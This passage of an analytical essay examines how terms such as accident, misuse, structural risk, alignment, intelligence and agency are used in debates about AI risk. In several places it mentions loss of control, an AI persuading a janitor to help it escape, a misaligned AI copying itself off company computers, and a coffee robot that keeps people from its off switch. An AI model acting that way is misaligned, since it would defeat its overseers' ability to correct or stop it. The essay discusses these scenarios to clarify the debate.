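A reader of the guide to structural risk complained that it treated the Uber crash too much like an accident, when the engineers had evidently put looking good ahead of safety. A co-author, by then less enthusiastic about the categories, agreed that the crash was only partly an accident. He wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. A disaster could be called misuse if it was mostly malice, an accident if mostly incompetence and structural if mostly incentives, but nobody knows what "mostly" means here, and he thought the labels added confusion.

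This seems right about the Uber crash, where one might find some incompetence, a great deal of pressure and no malice. It leaves out what the people involved knew, however. Another comment in the same exchange lists five grades from the law:

- intent, which corresponds roughly to misuse;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm;
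- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

The man who blows up an airliner for the insurance has oblique intent towards the passengers. The developers Krueger describes mostly fall under recklessness or negligence. The AI researcher Seb Farquhar also placed these between accident and misuse in a comment on the original post. "Accident" covers much less on this list than it does for Amodei and colleagues or for safety engineers. A lawyer and an engineer could therefore agree on every fact about a disaster at an AI laboratory and still disagree about whether it was an accident.

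### The labels in current documents

Several prominent documents now divide AI risk into categories without using the word "accident". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that came out of the intergovernmental AI summits, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks include lost jobs and the weakening of people's ability to think for themselves.

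"Malicious use" and "malfunctions" are close to the old pair under new names. "Malfunction" doesn't suggest that nobody is to blame, but it is worse than "accident" in another way, because it implies that something broke. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the category as systems that "fail or operate outside intended parameters". One of Bengio and colleagues' examples hardly fits. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong lesson from its training and acted on it competently, but nothing in it had broken.

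Loss of control also doesn't fit into a single category. Bengio and colleagues discuss it under malfunctions, though they say that an AI system might undermine human control because somebody designed or told it to, perhaps out of malice. In a slower kind of loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues set this kind aside and treat similar scenarios partly under systemic risks.

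The word "systemic" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. If a terrorist used such a model to make a deadly virus, a European regulator could call that a systemic risk, while Bengio and colleagues would list it under malicious use. Neither meaning is quite the same as "structural", which refers to incentives and competition.

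Google DeepMind's safety plan has four areas of risk. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define them as follows:

- In misuse, a user tells the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- In mistakes, the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, for example by overloading a power line that it didn't know needed maintenance.
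- Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues divide what Amodei and colleagues called accidents into mistakes and misalignment, depending on what the machine knows. They use "know" very broadly, so that it covers even an instinctive bias picked up in training. They separate the two because they group risks by how the harm might be prevented. Ordinary testing works well against mistakes, they argue, since nobody is trying to get around it. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They also leave out structural risks, because an AI developer can do little about them alone.

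Google DeepMind explains misalignment by describing the AI as an adversary, and speaks of "bad AI actors". Sharkey and *Proposal* had recommended the word "accident" partly because it doesn't imply malice. Google DeepMind's scheme brings back something that looks like malice and attributes it to the AI. It does so for an engineering reason, since defences against an opponent differ from defences against a fault, but a newspaper reader may take it as confirmation that the worry is about an evil robot.

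Shah and colleagues warn against treating their four areas as a classification, because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

Some academic work still divides AI risk into just two kinds. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) weigh the two dangers against each other, using "misalignment" where an earlier author might have written "accident".

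### Four cases

The table sorts four cases under Bensinger's rule and three of the published schemes. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, since the authors did not classify these cases.

| Case | Bensinger's rule | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses an AI system to attack a power grid | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
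| The Uber crash of 2018 | Accident | Accident with structural causes | Malfunction, roughly | Mistake, roughly |
| A would-be dictator builds an AI and loses control of it | Accident | Misuse and accident | Malfunction | Misalignment |
| Two armies' AI systems obey orders and kill everyone | Accident | Structural | No obvious place | Structural |

Only the hacker case is easy to classify, and even there Bensinger's wording doesn't quite fit. He refers to what the developers intended, and they didn't intend the attack. The table assumes he meant the intentions of whoever is directing the system.

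The Uber crash shows two meanings of "structural". Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it as an example of a disaster with structural causes. By Shah and colleagues' definition it is not a structural risk, because one engineer could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. The two positions are compatible. Leaving the brake on would have prevented that crash, but while the pressure remained, another engineer would probably have cut another corner, so the general risk of crashes would have stayed much the same. An investigator who has to explain one death will naturally look for the switch, and a regulator who wants fewer deaths next year has more reason to look at the pressure. (Bengio and colleagues deal only with general-purpose AI, so strictly speaking the car lies outside their scheme.)

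The schemes disagree about whether the dictator's malice matters. For Bensinger, it is irrelevant once the AI stops obeying him. Shah and colleagues reach a similar answer for a different reason, because their definition of misuse requires a user who goes against the developer's wishes, and the dictator is the developer. Their definition would not cover the case even if he had kept control of the AI and conquered the world, although most people would call that misuse.

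In the table, Bensinger calls the war between the two AI systems an accident because nobody wanted the outcome, while Byrnes would call it neither an accident nor misuse. The war involves no malice or malfunction and has little to do with the deployment of AI across the economy, so it doesn't fit well into any of Bengio and colleagues' three categories. The structural label fits best. Someone who had heard only of accidents and misuse would have to force this case into one of them or, more likely, would never think of it.

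### Three senses of "AI risk"

The term "AI risk" is no clearer than the categories it covers. In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017), Sharkey identifies three uses of it. "An AI risk" is any one danger from AI, which might be an accident, deliberate misuse, or harm from using AI as intended, such as mass unemployment. Without "an", "AI risk" means danger from AI, whatever its source, just as "fire risk" means danger from fire. Many people who worry about catastrophe use "AI risk" to mean only the risk of a catastrophic AI accident.

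Sharkey considers the last use inaccurate. He found it in material from several of the field's best-known organizations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though he says the accurate senses are more common. He thinks the inaccurate use makes people seem to disagree more than they do. For example, a roboticist may spend her career preventing collisions and also think talk of extinction is silly. If she says she isn't worried about "AI risk", she means the narrow sense, but an onlooker may conclude that she thinks AI is harmless.

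The narrow sense also has defenders, who argued for it in 2020 in a discussion under issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter and later became first author of the Google DeepMind plan, had suggested in the issue's title that AI risk might be solved without extra help from longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. One reader objected that this could be true only of some forms of AI risk. Shah replied that most listeners would take "AI risk" to mean accidental harm from a system pursuing goals that are not ours. As evidence, he mentioned four people a research group had interviewed because they were sceptical about AI risk, all of whom had argued against that particular danger.

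The objector wasn't persuaded. He said the four interviewees might have talked about accidents because the interviewers had signalled an interest in them, or because accidents were the danger they knew best. Neither would show that they wanted "AI risk" to mean only accidents. He compared that restriction to making "apple" mean "red apple", and pointed to an earlier series of articles that had defined AI risk as the risk of extinction caused by AI, without limiting it to accidents.

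Another participant wanted to keep the narrow sense because of how outsiders might react to a broader one. He feared that if "AI risk" covered everything, it would become a buzzword, journalists would attach scenes from the *Terminator* films to it, and machine learning researchers would stop trusting anyone who used it. The objector answered that a *Terminator* scenario is a technical accident, though an unrealistic one, so the narrow definition wouldn't exclude it. The defender of the narrow sense largely conceded, mainly because of the history, but still worried that a phrase covering every danger would attract people with strong opinions and no technical knowledge.

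He also said that people outside his circle who hear about AI risk most often assume it is neither technical nor about accidents. Shah had just said that he assumes the opposite by default. If both described their experience correctly, specialists who hear "AI risk" think of accidents, while newcomers think of something else, often misuse, as Alice did. The evidence about both groups is thin, only four interviews and one man's recollections, but it agrees with what Byrnes reported three years later.

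Shah and the objector agreed on two clear phrases, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Shah doubted that this would help much, because about five people were reading the comments and everyone else would keep using a mixture of terms. He preferred to follow common usage rather than try to reform it. The longer phrases did help with the original complaint, though. Asked about particular dangers, Shah said that he was still broadly optimistic about all of them, but that conversations during the previous week had made him less optimistic about races between developers. The newsletter's title had not indicated this.

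### What "safety" covers

In Avin's grid, "AI Safety" was another name for accident risk and "AI Security" for malicious use. Engineers who work on the safety and security of other systems distinguish the two by the direction of the harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety means keeping a system from harming people, property or nature, and that security means keeping outside forces, often hostile ones, from harming the system. A swindler's use of a chatbot to write a convincing letter would be a security problem in Avin's grid, but by Khlaaf's definitions it looks more like a safety problem, because the harm runs from the system to a person.

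Khlaaf's main complaint is that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. Safety engineers use "requirement" for a statement of what a system should do to satisfy somebody's wishes, and a system can meet all its requirements and still hurt people. For example, an automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before it turns. It also needs a safety rule. In Khlaaf's example, the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reached its lane but regularly caused crashes behind it would still meet the requirement. Khlaaf thinks AI builders have used this confusion to "abdicate safety" by treating a system as safe if it does what they meant.

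An alignment researcher might answer that a car that causes crashes isn't doing what anyone intended. That is a good reply if "alignment" means agreement with human values in general. Khlaaf responds that even well-meant specifications lead to harms nobody has thought of, so somebody still has to search for hazards and estimate their likelihood and severity. The disagreement is probably about more than terminology, because alignment researchers start from what people want a machine to do, while safety engineers start from the ways it could hurt someone.

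Security specialists now also work on problems that used to be classed as safety. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere about where work on AI security was most needed. Many of the resulting priorities are traditional, such as stopping foreign governments from stealing an AI model. But the study of "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced AI system attacks the computers it runs on, ranks near the top for cost-effectiveness. Avin would presumably have put that under "AI Safety" in 2018. Gekker and colleagues also want the field to agree on its terminology so that its members can communicate, which suggests that the experts themselves have noticed the confusion over terms.

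The word "safety" also causes trouble in politics. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the dispute between people who work on present harms, such as biased software, and people who work on the risk of extinction. The press often calls the first group "AI ethics" and the second "AI safety". They consider both names misleading. If "safety" means only protection from extinction, it seems to exclude the harm to a man whom the police arrest because of biased software. Reserving "ethics" for the first group overlooks that concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position.

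One proposal clarifies the terminology by adding a single adjective to "safety". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) recommends following the researcher Andrew Critch, who says "existential safety" when he means protection from existential risks and keeps "safety" for the wider subject.

### Aligned with whom

"Alignment" can refer to a system's values or only to its behaviour. Definitions also differ on whose intentions the system has to match. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Shah and colleagues count only the developer's intentions. If a company builds an AI to keep people scrolling through advertisements for as long as possible, and the AI succeeds, it is aligned with the developer, but many of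 its users, and perhaps society as a whole, would have grounds for calling it misaligned.

Bristow and colleagues add that the word suggests two well-defined things that only need to be brought into line. A person's goals, interests and stated preferences can differ from one another, and different people want incompatible things. They also dislike "misalignment" as a euphemism. If software unfairly rejects a woman's job application because its data is biased, she would hardly call the software misaligned.

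The most consequential confusion may be between alignment and the prevention of catastrophe. Krueger wrote a separate note saying that they differ, and a commenter on his post observed that solving the alignment problem would deal with accident risk but apparently not with structural risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They believe that some approaches could in principle avoid this trade-off, and they also recommend good governance and methods for controlling AI systems. A minister who hears that a laboratory has "solved alignment" and concludes that its AI is safe might relax the rules on who may use it just when those rules had become more important.

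## Intelligence

Bob's warning is about a "very capable" AI system. Most people who give the warning say "intelligent" or "superintelligent" instead, and their listeners already use "intelligent" for dogs, remarks at dinner and children who do well in exams. Minsky called "intelligence" a "suitcase word". As Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, explains, people have packed many separate things into it, including reasoning, perception, planning and self-awareness. Four meanings cause most of the trouble in arguments about AI:

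- the ability to achieve goals in many different situations;
- understanding of the human kind, including common sense about what other people want;
- performance on tests, such as IQ tests or the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems;
- consciousness, which means having experiences.

The qualities we call intelligence usually go together in people. A woman who is good at achieving her goals has normally learned to read other people, would do reasonably well on a test and is certainly conscious, so we seldom have to say which of these we mean when we call her intelligent. A machine can have one of these qualities without the others. A pocket calculator, for example, would get full marks in arithmetic without understanding anything.

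Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that even an IQ test measures only a few skills, as a proxy for an ability nobody can observe directly. They think people make the same shaky inference when they see a machine do well at particular tasks and credit it with some broader capacity. The publicity for the Munk Debates podcast *Be it resolved* (2021) warned of "superintelligent machines whose IQ far surpasses that of humans". But a machine could answer every question in an IQ test without having any means of hurting anybody.

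Consciousness is also irrelevant to Bob's warning, since a system without experiences could still do a great deal of damage. A listener who is sure that machines can't be conscious may reject the warning for that reason, without considering what Bob said.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Researchers who worry about catastrophe mostly mean the ability to achieve goals. The best-known exact definition of it comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, described intelligence informally as a "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they set out the mathematics at length:

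Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
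- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, a weighted total of how well it does everywhere.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. If the shortest program that describes an environment is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024; at 20 bits, it is about one in a million. An agent that excels in only one environment still gets a low score. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real machine, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language one chooses. The formula is therefore useful mainly as a precise statement of what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence.

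Each environment sets its own rewards. An agent might earn them in one environment by curing patients and in another by poisoning them, and skill at either raises its score. The score doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent. The agent need not be conscious, and it has to understand people only where doing so earns a reward. Legg told The World of Intelligence (2005), a magazine, that he and Hutter wanted to define a broader concept than intelligence in the human sense, with human intelligence as one case.

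### Russell and Mitchell

In February 2021 the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute debated whether the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the great threats to human survival. Russell argued that it is and Mitchell argued that it is not, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

Russell's example was King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then lost his food and his family. The Computing Community Consortium, whose council included Mitchell, reports that Russell compared Midas's wish to a fixed objective such as maximizing clicks on a web page. A machine with that objective gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out.

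Mitchell replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post about the debate, recounts her example of a general-purpose AI that uses up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. She said such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

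According to the post, Russell and Mitchell were using "intelligence" to mean two different things. Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. In this view, they did not really disagree about powerful machines, and should have moved on to discussing whether a machine with the capacity Russell described could be dangerous if it lacked the quality Mitchell described.

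Stated without the word "intelligent", Russell's claim is that people may build machines that are extremely good at achieving whatever outcome they are set, before anyone knows how to specify an outcome people would be happy with. Mitchell claims that the energy-burning machine has badly misunderstood its instructions, and Russell can agree. Whether to call the machine superintelligent is then a question about the word, and the answer doesn't change how much energy the machine uses.

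However, Mitchell's concern went beyond the word. Two months later, in a long interview with Harris (2021) in *Existential risk from AI*, she doubted that anyone could build the machine in her example. She thinks the parts of intelligence are too entangled to separate. Humans probably evolved large brains to cope with a complicated social life, and children become intelligent by growing up among other people. She would "wager" that a machine can't reach human-level intelligence without something similar. Harris summarizes her as expecting machines to pick up common sense and ethics along the way.

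That is a claim about how minds develop, and Russell could deny it without disputing what any word means. So the debate was partly verbal, in Chalmers's terms, and the forum post was wrong to treat it as entirely verbal.

### Understanding people and doing what they want

Mitchell's claim has two parts, one much better supported than the other. The stronger part is that a machine can't become very powerful in human society without understanding people, and she may well be right. Harris, who thinks the arguments for existential risk are sound, came close to agreeing. Discussing a common scenario in which an AI persuades a passing janitor to help it escape, he remarked that it would need to understand the janitor. Since 2021, chatbots trained on enormous amounts of human writing have also become very good at working out what loosely worded requests mean. Learning from that writing is much more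 social than being the "brain in a vat" that Mitchell thought computer scientists had in mind, though it isn't the same as growing up in a family.

The other part is the mistaken assumption that a machine that understands people will act as they wish. A con man understands his victims and uses that understanding to cheat them. One commenter under the forum post grants that a capable AI could tell what we say from what we mean, but doubts that it would then correct its own aims to match what we mean. The commenter compares it to a grown child who learns that his parents wanted him to have different desires and keeps his own.

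Harris put a human version of this to Mitchell, asking about sociopaths and Hitler. She didn't think the comparison was valid. She said sociopaths have emotions and a social upbringing, but with "some kind of deficit", and can do great damage. Her answer shows that sociopaths are a poor model for a machine that has had no upbringing. But it also implies that a person can grow up in human society, function well in it and still lack concern for others. If socialization can fail in this way with humans, it is not much of a guarantee that machines will care about others.

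Mitchell made another concession that brings her closer to Russell than the debate suggests. Harris said that a system might find a "dangerously creative" way to meet its objective, with a flaw much less obvious than killing everyone to reduce carbon emissions. Mitchell called this a good counter-argument, though she hadn't seen that subtlety in Russell's work. She offered Bitcoin as a human example, because its brilliant inventors may not have foreseen how much energy it would consume. She also said that giving autonomy to machines that "are not intelligent at all" was much more of a threat than superintelligence.

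Russell would call some of those machines intelligent, if they were capable enough. He and Mitchell both fear systems that pursue an objective competently but without good sense. They disagree about how powerful such a system can become before it either acquires good sense or stops working, and neither had much evidence about that in 2021. Mitchell also argued in the debate that true AI was far off, because seventy years of research had proved harder than anyone expected. The five years of research after that forecast were much less discouraging.

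### The orthogonality thesis

Mitchell was rejecting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis when she told Harris that she did not believe in separating intelligence from values "at all". The thesis, which Bostrom set out in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.) Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out how to achieve things. The standard illustration is a machine that plans far better than any human and uses that skill to make as many paperclips as possible.

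A chess program shows why many researchers find this plausible. If programmers reverse the way it scores positions, it will try to lose, but it will plan just as skillfully and look just as many moves ahead. Nobody has done this with something as complicated as a human mind, and Mitchell might say that the example works only because a chess program is so narrow.

If "intelligence" includes good sense about what people value, Bostrom's thesis is false by definition, because a mind without that sense would not count as intelligent. If it means capability, Mitchell needs evidence that capability brings good aims. Her argument about socialization is meant to provide it, but that argument concerns how intelligence develops in humans, while Bostrom's thesis covers all possible minds. She could grant that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and still think that nobody will produce one by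 training a machine on human culture.

The thesis removes one reason for confidence, the idea that a sufficiently clever machine would be bound to see what is right. Its main limit is that it does not show which goals developers are likely to produce, so Bob still needs an argument that training will often go wrong. The agent that ran to the coin's old position is a small example of such a failure, and a machine that outplans humanity would be a much larger one.

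### The objection about domination

Other sceptics accept that goals are separate from intelligence and find that reassuring. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fear of AI confuses intelligence with motivation. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans are ambitious and aggressive because evolution favoured those who competed successfully for food, mates and status. They concluded that a machine, which has no such history, will not want to rule anybody unless someone builds it that way.

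Pinker's premise is close to Bostrom's thesis, which Mitchell rejects. Mitchell expects intelligence to bring good sense, whereas Pinker expects it to bring no wishes at all. Both arguments may be comforting, but they can't simply be combined. LeCun and Mitchell nevertheless argued on the same side when the Munk Debates returned to the subject on 22 June 2023. The Hub interviewed all four speakers for that debate.

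Pinker's objection works against anyone who reasons that a machine will want power because it is clever. It also weakens vaguer warnings. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In that passage Wang doesn't say what the machine would be trying to do, so Pinker could reasonably ask why it would take control from anyone.

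Russell replies that it might do so in pursuit of a mundane goal. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so keeping people away from the switch helps it succeed. A capable enough robot would work this out even if it had no wish to dominate people and no fear of death. This is the "instrumental convergence" that Bob mentioned to Alice too early.

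LeCun has answered that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that they would correct mistakes as they appeared. He and Russell agree that a badly specified objective would be dangerous. They disagree about how reliably engineers can avoid one or notice it in time, which is no longer a dispute about a drive to dominate.

So the reply defeats the objection to Bob's view, since Bob never said the machine would want power, but it doesn't prove him right. It assumes a system that pursues its objective persistently enough to try to overcome obstacles, and whether AI systems have goals in that sense is a separate dispute. Pinker's evolutionary argument has also become weaker, because language models learn by imitating human writing, which contains plenty of ambition and aggression. A machine might pick up something like these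 motives without having evolved them.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

Adding "general" to "intelligence" has not made the term clearer. Mitchell told Harris that "general intelligence" is hard to define, and that some people think it doesn't exist because they see humans as just having a particular collection of skills. She doesn't go that far, but thinks the term needs a fuller definition.

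Organizations have defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in different ways. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with tests adapted from human psychology. Their scale includes memory, so a system that forgot every conversation would score badly, but it might still do a great deal of paid work. Two people could therefore agree about what such a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI.

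"Superintelligence" usually means something beyond that. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that it surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban it. Their bill, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains *or* is capable of destroying humanity. The second criterion has little to do with intelligence. A system with little intelligence might qualify if it controlled enough missiles, and so might one that could only design viruses, but did so very well.

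Counting some systems as superintelligent only because they are dangerous may be sensible in a law. The ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and legislators have no particular reason to care what else the machine that causes one can do. But this makes the word useless for arguing about whether superintelligence is dangerous. The bill is clearer where it names abilities. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Experts could argue about whether a given system has these abilities without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

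### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would now call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI".

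The order borrows its definition of "Super Intelligence" from an existing statute on artificial intelligence, so the term covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by humans. This seems to include spam filters. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. But it calls for the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition, which Stanciuc says Kratsios had 60 days to do.

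The White House's new name for artificial intelligence is a very clear example of the purely verbal change Chalmers discusses. The technology and its legal definition are the same, but the connotations are very different, and the White House chose the name for those connotations. According to the order, today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence, and the new name better captures their "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". Giella reports that Trump has described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

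Compliance has been patchy. Giella found that the State Department describes one project on its website as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep it too, except for frontier language models at or near superintelligence in the older sense.

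The president's term, "Super Intelligence", and the industry's term, "superintelligence", look different in print but sound the same. Suppose Bob tells a federal official that superintelligence might kill everyone. If the official has just replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in a report on weather forecasting, the official might reasonably think that Bob is warning about AI that forecasts the weather. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could think that he wants to ban all AI, although Casar said that the bill would not even pause all of it.

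Trump himself seems to have had trouble abandoning the older meaning. On 4 December he said, "Sometimes it might be too super," and added that people should be a little careful with it.

### Whether "AI" means anything

Luccioni and LaCroix think the confusion starts with the term "AI". People use it for mathematical methods, particular models, commercial products, research programmes, data centres and machines that don't yet exist, and they often switch between these without noticing. No one has found a test for what counts as AI that everyone accepts, and Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that the things people call AI share a common nature. They describe protests where the posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. All of these are complaints about "AI", but a government that dealt with one would not have dealt with the others.

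They mention a proposal to replace "AI" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences" (SALAMI). Their only objection is that the name implies the research is systematic.

Their description of how people talk is convincing, but they draw a very strong conclusion from it. They argue that if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern AI must fail. Sinha agrees that AI has no single essence but thinks regulators can still work with it. He compares it to what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, where the members of a group have overlapping features but no single feature is common to all of them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has analysed privacy in the same way, as a cluster of different protections, and countries still have privacy laws. A law can list the systems or uses it covers, as the Sanders and Casar bill tries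 to do with its precursor characteristics.

The criticism counts against a sentence like "AI will kill us all", which could be about anything from a chatbot to a future machine that runs an army. It is much weaker against the longer version of Bob's warning, which describes a highly capable system that behaves in ways its developers didn't want and can't stop. Luccioni and LaCroix would probably still object, because they consider superintelligence speculative and think it may never exist. But that is a prediction about engineering, and the many meanings of "AI" are not evidence for it.

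## Agency and goals

Russell's robot keeps people away from its off switch only if it pursues the coffee persistently enough to treat them as an obstacle. People disagree about whether real AI systems have goals in that way, and the dispute is hard to follow because "goal" and "agent" each have several senses, some far more demanding than others. A heating engineer might say that a boiler control has the goal of keeping a house at 20 degrees. A judge who asks about a defendant's goals wants to know what he had in mind when he acted, and may use the answer to decide whether to punish him.

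The senses that matter here run roughly from thin to thick:

1. Regulation: the system acts to keep some quantity near a set value.
2. Predictability: people can best predict the system by supposing that it wants something and will choose sensible ways of getting it.
3. Planning: the system works out steps towards an outcome, carries them out over a long period and revises them when something goes wrong.
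4. Responsible intention: the system consciously means to do what it does, and others can hold it to account.

### Dennett's chess computer

The second sense comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone taking the physical stance traces the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour. Someone taking the design stance reads the program and follows its instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to do this. A human opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational for a player who wanted to win and knew where the pieces stood. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

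He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires. His opponent could call them "Intentional whatnots" and would predict the same moves. The stance also doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. It is a tactic, and the same person can switch to the physical stance when the machine needs repair. Anyone who dislikes the tactic can refuse to use it, but should then expect to lose to the computer at chess.

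One can also take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, and say that it switched on the heating because it wanted the room warmer and thought the room was cold. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a condition that helps to explain why this sounds silly. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and nothing else, but saying that the animal wants food does. A thermostat does one thing for one mechanical reason, so by this condition, saying that it wants something seems to add nothing.

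### Profiles of agency

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton doubt that agency fits on a single scale. Their University of Michigan working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), describes seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of each available action, choosing between actions, planning and monitoring itself, learning from surprises, and doing all of this without outside control.

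A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds somewhere on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor gets dusty is roughly comparable. Chai and Railton are willing to call both agents, provided people remember how limited they are. A grain of sand tossed by a current might move in the same pattern as the larva, but nothing organizes the grain's movements around a task.

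Coding agents such as Claude Code are much better known. They break a task into sub-goals and use software tools to complete it, though a person usually supplies the final goal. Chai and Railton see little reason to think existing AI agents have experiences, and regard a chatbot's supportiveness as a shallow simulation.

Their other example of an artificial agent is a company. A company can outlive all its members, own property that belongs to none of them, pursue its own goals and pay fines, all without a mind of its own. So an agent can have responsibility without conscious intention, although the fourth sense includes both.

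| | Regulation | Predictable by ascribing goals | Long-term planning | Conscious intention | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, but the mechanism is simpler | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, within a game | Yes | Only within a game | No | No |
| Current AI agent | Yes | Often | Yes, on tasks that people set | Probably not | No, its owner or maker answers for it |
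| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though its managers have it | Yes |

An AI agent and a company are more like each other than either is like a thermostat. Neither is likely to be conscious, and both can carry out a plan that no single employee or user worked out in detail. Courts and legislatures have had centuries to decide how to treat companies, but AI agents are new.

### Agency as something people grant

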